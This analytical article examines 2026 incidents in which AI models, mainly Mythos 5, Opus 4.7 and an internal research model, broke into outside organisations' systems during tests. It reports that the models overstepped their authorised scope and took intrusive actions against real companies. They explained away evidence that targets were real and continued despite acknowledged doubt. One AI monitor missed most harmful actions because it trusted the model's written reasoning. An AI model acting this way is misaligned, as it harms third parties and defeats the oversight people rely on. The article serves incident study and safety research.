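Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gave the evidence for them. The first problem was *biased reasoning*, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing. The second was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep working on a task even when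 this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models had written.

### Resampling as a causal test

Much of the new evidence came from *resampling*, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a record, often after editing what it sees. The investigator cuts off the record shortly before a harmful action and changes one thing, such as a line of output that indicates whether a server is real. The model then continues from there many times, and the investigator counts how often it takes the action. The effect of the edit is

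$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{edited record}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{unedited record}).$$

This is a counterfactual test in which the model can respond to the change, whereas some failure-attribution methods leave the later steps as recorded.

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when the signs of reality get stronger:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The model recognises that the target may be real, and harmful action becomes rarer |
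| Biased reasoning | The model explains the signs away and continues |
| Recklessness | The model admits that the target may be real and continues |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model could start with an honest mistake, defend it with biased reasoning and still be willing to take risks when doubts arise.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all. Researchers showed each output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it indicated a real or a simulated system. The copies read 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read only about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

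The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the outputs where the original took a position, only about 1.5% treated the case as real.

The copies also had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone who had seen it would reasonably need more evidence to conclude that a system was real. Suppose that the instruction makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and that each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet. After *n* independent outputs, the odds in favour of a simulation are

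$$\frac{1000}{2^n}.$$

The odds are about even after 10 outputs and about 1,000 to 1 against after 20. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Its outputs were not independent, because one very complete replica of the internet would have explained all of them. However, the model never systematically tested whether it was in such a replica. The false instruction can therefore explain why the model started with the wrong conclusion, but not why it held that conclusion for so long.

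Anthropic then paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in nearly 90% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the software. The evidence that the systems were real had grown over the same period, so an unbiased reader should have become more willing to acknowledge the possibility.

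The model's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence:

- It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.
- When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated to certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.
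- In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1–2%, although the question contained no new information about the target.

These results support the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, but they do not show that it secretly knew the truth. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. But its text is sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence.

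### Continuing despite doubt

The clearest evidence of recklessness comes from re-runs at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the share of re-runs in which the model stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful action stayed at about 45%. That rate should have fallen sharply if the incident had been only an honest mistake.

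If both figures describe the same re-runs, then in at least

$$88\% + 45\% - 100\% = 33\%$$

of them, the model stated that the target might be real and acted anyway. Biased reasoning alone does not explain this, because the model had acknowledged the evidence. In one re-run it noted that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

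However, "might be real" can express anything from serious doubt to a remote possibility. After such re-runs, researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos 5 may therefore have thought that real harm was possible but unlikely. Continuing would still be reckless if the possible harm was serious and checking was easy.

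When researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. These results, and the unchanged rate after weaker evidence, are consistent with the model continuing unless it was certain that the target was real. But real systems rarely include a statement that they are not replicas, so the line may have worked partly by alerting the model that someone was testing it.

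The plan also seems to have gained momentum as the model worked on it. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This result raises doubts about one of Anthropic's proposed fixes, which is to state in every test prompt which systems are in scope, because a prompt at the start would be hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered. Models may give more weight to their original instructions than to a reminder partway through, but this experiment did not test that.

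### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. In its reasoning during re-runs, the model questioned who owned the target or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. The researchers therefore edited the cues about whether the target was real separately from the cues about whether the model had permission.

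| Information added | Any engagement with the company's system | Intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per version. If so, the evidence that the company was real made a difference of one re-run, while the notice about permission made a difference of 22. With so few re-runs, the evidence could still have had a moderate effect, but the model already thought that the company was real, so there was little doubt for it to remove.

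The result supports the view that Opus 4.7 mistakenly believed it had permission and would mostly have respected a clear prohibition, which counts partly in its favour. But when researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of answers, and when they then asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that it had none. It could have found the error by asking itself that second question, and it was reckless not to do so before attacking a company it knew to be real.

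The prompt also contributed, because it set no limits on where the model could look. If the instructions had included the operator's note, Opus 4.7 would probably have left the company alone.

### The research model and the missing exit

The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then searched for it. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. Separate copies of the model read 66% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while the model had read only 31% that way in its original reasoning. This bias against seeing the system as real was smaller than Mythos 5's, and the research model always admitted at least some bias when researchers asked.

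Researchers tested whether the model would rather have quit by adding a command to its instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When re-run from the point where the target shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. From the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of re-runs. These results count against the idea that the model was determined to attack whatever it could reach, and they show that the lack of an exit was a cause, at least from the earlier point.

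A fourth incident, which Anthropic had missed in July, supports the same conclusion. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually entered an outside organisation's system. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented the harm, but a model that can't finish or leave a task should still not treat other organisations' systems as part of it.

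Resampling also weakened one reason for optimism from July, that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, sometimes writing the first sentence of its reasoning themselves.

| Sentence at the start of its reasoning | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A neutral one | 14% |
| The target is real | 100% |
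| The internet is simulated | 0% |

The model may therefore have stopped by luck. The neutral sentence is a control, because inserting any sentence may change the model's behaviour. Even compared with the control's 14%, the sentence about reality made a very large difference. The model would stop if it clearly accepted that the target was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion on its own.

If the stretches were independent, a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions would give the model about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if it kept making the same mistake for the same reason, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

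### Why the misconfiguration is still a cause

The revised diagnosis adds faults in the models without removing the operational one. The counterfactual test identifies several causes:

| Change | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Keep the test machines offline | The models would have had no open path to outside systems |
| Prohibit access to outside systems | Opus 4.7 obeyed an operator's note, and Mythos 5 usually obeyed a recent reminder |
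| Provide an exit that works | The research model quit in 40% to 100% of re-runs |
| Use another model | Opus 5 always stopped at Mythos 5's decision point, but almost never at the research model's |

No outside organisation would have suffered harm if the connection had been closed and the models had stayed within the test, or if the connection had been open and the models had recognised the danger and stopped. The misconfiguration and the models' behaviour were both necessary for the harm, just as the operator's inattention and the software's design were in Tempe, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the "proximate cause", but this reflects where the sequence began and doesn't mean it mattered more.

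The misconfiguration also explains why several tests failed in similar ways. The same partner had built all four, and Anthropic had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration itself, so the tests did not provide independent chances to notice the problem.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access that it had provided deliberately, and the model again took unauthorised actions against outsiders. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the behaviour severe. Because the behaviour occurred without the misconfiguration, it supports the finding of a fault in the model. The accidental connection was still necessary for the harm in Anthropic's own tests.

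Among other repairs, Anthropic now recommends removing the false premise by writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the machines are accidentally online, when the old wording would be false and might mislead the model.

### Limits of the replays

The re-runs covered only parts of each incident. They often started from a record in which the model had already behaved badly, so some of the bad behaviour may have simply continued from there. When a re-run lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, which may not have been realistic.

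The researchers relied on AI graders to classify most of the results and could not check every classification themselves. Anthropic is more confident in differences between versions of a record than in the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both versions. The absolute rates also depend on what each experiment counted and over how many turns. Mythos 5 took harmful action in about 45% of re-runs from its decision point in one experiment, and proceeded from the same point in about 77% in another. These results don't contradict each other, but neither percentage can be treated as the overall probability that Mythos 5 would act.

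A model's account of its own behaviour is also unreliable, because the answers depended on how researchers worded the question and who the model thought would read them. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This preference is odd after July, when the models' written reasoning misled the company. The strongest evidence for the revised diagnosis is how behaviour changed after an edit, because it doesn't depend on the model knowing or reporting why it acted.

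Anthropic built new simulated tests in which models could start from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in normal use, because an automated examiner was trying to elicit misbehaviour. The tests also can't measure how well a model distinguishes simulation from reality, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. The same belief may lead it to behave dangerously in reality.

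### The search for a cause in training

The replays can identify what triggered an action, but not why the model tended to respond that way. Anthropic searched its training records for an explanation and found no definitive root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common over time, but it did not.

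Some training tasks may have taught a more specific habit. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by noting that a website was simulated. It was right about the website, because training takes place mostly in simulations. A model trained this way may assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, and may also have learned that anything is acceptable in one. Anthropic raises the first possibility but has not shown that it caused the incident.

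The most informative finding is that people at Anthropic chose to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. Anthropic had also trained a version with those tasks. The released version did slightly worse on safety tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it more usable.

In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 a broader set of such tasks. This version averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. The experiment doesn't show that keeping them would have prevented the incident, because Anthropic had only a few early ones when it removed them. But it is evidence that the removal contributed to a fault in the model.

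### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to starting an investigation with the model at all. They discuss a separate incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They argue that words such as "rogue" present the outcome as a machine's independent choice, although people set the machine's goals and limits. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk supplying the company with a defence.

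They point to a series of decisions, which they reconstructed mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were getting internet access that the rules did not allow | Did not shut them down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity | Staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Another alert had revealed a serious compromise of an internal system | Fixed part of the problem, then resumed the tests |
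| 19–20 July | Another alert, then confirmation that its own models had broken into Hugging Face on 10–13 July | Began shutting down the research models on 23 July |

Permanently stopping the tests at any of the first three points would probably have prevented the intrusion, so the decisions to continue pass the counterfactual test, whatever explains the models' behaviour. Those decisions also matter for blame because the people who made them had received warnings. Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating such incidents as "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable.

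The word "rogue" has nevertheless spread into official inquiries. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) was given at a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Even *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urges the government to examine systemic failures, uses the term. The word doesn't describe Anthropic's incidents well. The models worked alone on their assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to conceal what they had done.

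The objection applies less directly to Anthropic, because by its own account nobody there had seen a warning and ignored it. But part of the reason nobody saw one is that the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. An analyst using Leveson's CAST would ask why the people responsible for this monitoring had thought it adequate. Anthropic's September assessment covers the models' reasoning much more fully than these choices.

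Anthropic replies that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". A company that treated the incidents only as containment failures would fix its configuration but might leave the model's fault in place. The UK AI Security Institute's test shows why fixing the configuration would not be enough, since the connection in that test was deliberate.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself an AI model, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor was not an independent safeguard when it saw the reasoning, because it then shared the model's false assumption.

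The two positions are compatible if investigators keep fault and blame separate. A model can be faulty in the way a car's brakes can be, and the manufacturer is still answerable. Investigating the model's behaviour also uncovered the decision about Mythos 5's training tasks, which an investigation confined to the test environment would have missed. The critics are right that an investigation is incomplete if it stops at the model, but examining the model is still necessary because the people responsible need to know which of their decisions produced the behaviour.

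### Independent investigation

Anthropic built the models, commissioned the tests and investigated the result, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

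According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants an investigation to cover both the agent's behaviour and its root cause. On the behaviour, METR wants to know which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the root cause, it wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address it.

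Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests *ablation* tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests could help show whether that data caused the behaviour, where Anthropic's search found only correlations. They are expensive because each one requires training a model again, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

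These questions focus on the model more than Nguyen and colleagues would like. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the OpenAI incident, illustrates their concern. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, carried out the investigation. According to the opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation, and therefore most of the decisions in the table above.

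In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's own report contained little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that METR was not independent at all, since OpenAI could refuse it access to the next incident if it disliked the findings. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that METR softened its report, though this doesn't show that it did.

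Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering all four incidents and giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its systems for safety reviews. Greater access makes METR more dependent on Anthropic, and Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the October arrangement raises questions about independence.

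Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Neither document is METR's investigation of the four incidents.

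Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found near misses in which models had used other misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. Investigators could compare those runs with the four incidents to see what made the difference.

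METR's *Updates* listed no findings on the Anthropic incidents as of 23 November 2026. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's report on OpenAI. But the September assessment remains the main published evidence for the revised diagnosis, and it comes from Anthropic, whose models and tests were at fault.
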